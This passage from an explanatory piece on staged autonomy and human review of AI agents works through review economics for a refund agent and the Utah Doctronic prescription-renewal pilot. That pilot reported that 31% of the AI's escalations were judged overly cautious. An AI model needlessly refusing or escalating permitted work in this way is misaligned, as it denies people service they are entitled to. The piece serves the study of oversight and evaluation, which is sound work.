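where *e* is the agent's error rate, *s* the reviewer's sensitivity and *f* the false override rate. If the bracket is zero or negative, review doesn't reduce errors and can't pay for itself.

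| Reviewer and cases reviewed | Cost | Errors removed on balance | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attentive, all 10,000 requests | $20,000 | 210 | $95 |
| Attentive, the 1,000 refusals | $2,000 | 226 | $9 |
| Attentive, the 800 requests below 97% confidence | $1,600 | 246 | $6.50 |
| Tired, all 10,000 requests | $20,000 | 12 | $1,667 |

The tired reviewer (*s* = 0.10, *f* = 0.004) corrects 50 errors and introduces 38. Having even the attentive reviewer check everything loses money, because removing 210 errors at the shop's figure of $50 each saves $10,500, less than the review costs. Checking only the 800 least certain requests costs $1,600 and saves about $12,300, so it is a better option than checking all requests or none.

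Full review also becomes harder to justify as the agent improves. If the agent's error rate fell to 3%, the attentive reviewer would remove a net total of only 46 errors, and the break-even cost would rise to about $435.

The shop only has to audit overrides to estimate the break-even cost, because an error that the reviewer misses occurs with or without review. In the two-part audit, 136 of 200 overrides were correct. Allowing for chance, the break-even cost is between about $70 and $150. If errors cost $100 each, the shop would have to audit more overrides to be confident that full review saves money.

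A few very expensive errors can account for most of the average cost of an error. Suppose 199 errors in 200 cost $30 each and the other one costs $50,000. The average is then about $280, and full review by the attentive reviewer easily saves more than it costs, if the reviewer catches the expensive errors as often as the small ones.

### When to step back

The shop should supervise the agent more closely after changing its model, even before any errors appear, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. It can run the new version on 1,000 requests that experts have already scored and count the answers that differ from the old version's. Some answers may differ only because an agent can respond differently each time it runs, so the shop should also count how many differ between two runs of the old version. If the first count is much higher, the shop should treat the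 new version as a new agent and begin with a silent trial. The shop should take the same steps after changing the agent's instructions, tools or refund policy.

A change in the mix of cases can also be a reason to lower the level of autonomy. Because the agent is wrong far more often on refusals than on approvals, a rise in refusals from 10% to 15% of its decisions would raise its error rate from 5% to 6.4%, just under the shop's limit of 6.5%. The shop could restore compulsory human approval whenever refusals exceed 15% of decisions for two weeks, without waiting for an audit.

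Automatic triggers, like the one that returns Claude Code's auto mode to manual approval, are more reliable than a manager's judgement, because the manager may have argued for adopting the agent.

Lowering the level of autonomy also requires people who can do the work. Reviewing all 1,000 of the refund desk's weekly decisions takes about 16 hours. If the shop has dismissed its reviewers, or they have lost the skill to decide requests themselves, its trigger for lowering autonomy will have little effect.

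### Utah's agreement on prescription renewals

Utah has published an unusually full record of a staged increase in autonomy. In January 2026, the company Doctronic launched an AI system there to renew prescriptions under a temporary waiver of state rules. Patients prove their identity, photograph an old label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. The system can renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

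The review phases appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title includes the word "Draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
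| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some press accounts differ from the agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10% of cases are checked in phase two. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the phase one limit as 250 requests in each group of medicines. These accounts may be mistaken, or they may reflect later changes, since the agreement allows the state to amend the plan in writing.

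The choice of unit matters because 250 requests in each group of medicines would provide some evidence about every group, while the first 250 patients overall might include only a few who take blood thinners. The agreement lists at least nine groups, so counting by group would require at least 2,250 requests.

For phase one, the agreement lists three benchmarks: the share of requests the AI approves, how often it agrees with physicians, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy. It sets no passing threshold for any of them, so nobody could know beforehand which results would let the system move past phase one. The first benchmark could also reward the wrong behaviour, because the company can raise the approval rate by escalating fewer cases.

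The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company must report monthly. But the three phases include no automatic trigger for returning to an earlier phase, and they don't require a changed system to restart at phase one. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

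### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. It also argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient's dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without that assessment, patients could remain on outdated treatment for months or years.

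The state refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). It argued that the pilot was operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal before it took effect. It also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the system would have to show consistent safety before each new phase. It invited the board to review the data, including agreement and escalation rates.

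This reply addresses the risk better in phase one than in later phases, when renewals would take effect without prior approval. Even in phase one, how convincing it is depends on how many bad renewals the physicians would catch. None of the agreement's benchmarks measures this, although the state could have tested it by planting a few unsuitable renewals in the queue.

### The first five months

According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 cases, that gives:

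| | Physician found renewal appropriate | Physician saw a need for human attention | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The 69% is the system's escalation precision. If the AI should also have escalated the 65 renewals that physicians questioned, it escalated 193 of the 258 cases that needed a human, an escalation recall of about 75%. The 91% looks better because it includes the many easy renewals.

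The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might avoid some of the 87 unnecessary escalations but also lose some of the 193 useful ones. Recall measured before the change would no longer apply.

The company has also publicised an agreement rate of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare, this is the share of cases in which at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second physician looked at a case when the first did not approve the renewal. By this standard, only about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals would count as missed escalations, and recall would rise to about 90%.

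The second review could only raise the score, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved. Suppose two physicians judged independently and would each approve 80% of a system's renewals. Then 96% of the renewals would get approval from at least one of them. A second opinion is still a reasonable way to settle a disagreement, since the first physician may have been too strict, but a fairer procedure would also send the second physician a random sample of the first's approvals.

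### What the physicians could see

The reviewers were Doctronic physicians judging their own employer's product. They may have been conscientious, but the company needed high agreement to reach the next phase. Patients whose cases the system escalates also go to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report. That could give the company a reason to escalate too many cases rather than too few.

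The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about dizziness, or a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the AI and the physician would both lack that fact and could easily agree on the wrong decision. Such errors would not lower the 91% or the 97%.

The pilot relies on a record of dispensed medicines and the patient's answers. According to the state AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a full health record could add information such as blood tests, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and notes from recent hospital visits. The office notes that pharmacists and telehealth doctors also often renew prescriptions without a full record, but concedes that missing history matters most for chronic disease, the pilot's main focus. It recommends encouraging patients, but not requiring them, to share their records or accept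 a free telehealth appointment.

The list of medicines in the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, and a combination of sacubitril and valsartan for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic notes that both require blood tests for safe use. Part of the memorandum's reasoning, however, is that the list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Nonalgorithmic also quotes a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that rules cannot trigger escalation based on data the system does not have.

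The memorandum proposes reducing autonomy for particular drugs. It would remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three medicines that prevent blood clots, any warning sign of bleeding would send the request to a physician, and patients would have to see one after about 90 days and then twice a year. These changes are more targeted than suspending the whole programme because they restore human judgement where a wrong renewal could do the most harm.

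The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone aren't enough to show that the system can safely work independently. It asked for independently validated evidence first, including evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems. It also warned that physicians may trust the system's recommendations too much. An audit by outside physicians with full health records would address both concerns but cost far more than a review of the AI's own notes.

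### Results up to the autumn

About three months after launch, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its system and the physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

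A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, especially early on. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm only if the company becomes aware of it, and a patient who has a bad reaction may tell a hospital and never contact Doctronic. Following up a random sample of patients a few months after renewal would give better evidence.

On 22 October, the public radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, or about a quarter at most. The earlier figure of 72% is much higher, probably because it has a different denominator. The 2,317 requests may include those from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that wasn't on the list. A report on coverage should count these groups separately,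 because a patient who gives up halfway hasn't received the faster service that the pilot promises.

Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 of the reviewed renewals, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI on those concerns. Fewer than 600 requests were completed, so if all 13 were among them, they would make up at least 2.2% of the total. That is roughly in line with the 3% of renewals that neither physician approved in the first five months.

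These volumes would also make phase three hard to interpret. Even if the system had renewed all of the roughly 257 requests it received each month, a 10% sample would contain only about 26 renewals. If reviewers found no errors in a month's sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%, by the rule of three. The state would have to combine many months of samples or review a larger share until the programme grows.

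In March, the commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun a review by ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic. In October, the state announced new clinical pilots and outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI are among the companies with pilots (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The programme was therefore expanding before the independent review of its first results had finished.

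### A pilot with numerical thresholds

Utah's agreement with Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, has thresholds that the Doctronic agreement lacks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review the first 250 decisions before the prescription is sent, and must agree with more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after the prescription is sent, and must agree with more than 99% before the programme moves to monthly random samples.

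The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would pass it about 89% of the time, one with 2% about 44% of the time, and one with 3% about 13% of the time. The second threshold allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, so a weaker system is much less likely to pass both.

Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would meet Legion's first threshold of 98%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Legion's list of medicines is much narrower, and it also depends on what counts as agreement. A company could reach 98% more easily if it could ask a second physician about every objection.

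An agreement threshold is also easier to pass when reviewers are inattentive. With a threshold of 98%, the refund agent would fail with its attentive reviewer, while the agent that is wrong twice as often would pass with the tired one. An agreement threshold therefore needs a second threshold for reviewer sensitivity.

### How companies set the gate in 2026

Many companies are deciding whether automated tests are enough to let an agent change live software without a person's approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of 140 people in August. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed such changes in specific low-risk cases, and another 24% were working towards allowing them within a year. The combined 56% was down from 75% in July. The share who expected to keep human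 review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The actual drop may be smaller. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of its readers and panel members in the two months, and the August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases. That difference doesn't fully explain the drop, because the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled over the same month, from 31% to 59%, which suggests the groups may have differed in other ways. The August figure also has a margin of error, from roughly 47% to 65%, because it is based on about 118 respondents whose organisations use agents.

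The survey covered whether companies require human approval, but the published results don't include the error rate at which they would remove or restore it. The results do show that tests before release miss some failures. Of the respondents whose organisations run such tests, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. The tests aren't necessarily poor, because a company that releases 50 changes a year, each with a 2% chance of such a failure, has a 64% chance of at least one.
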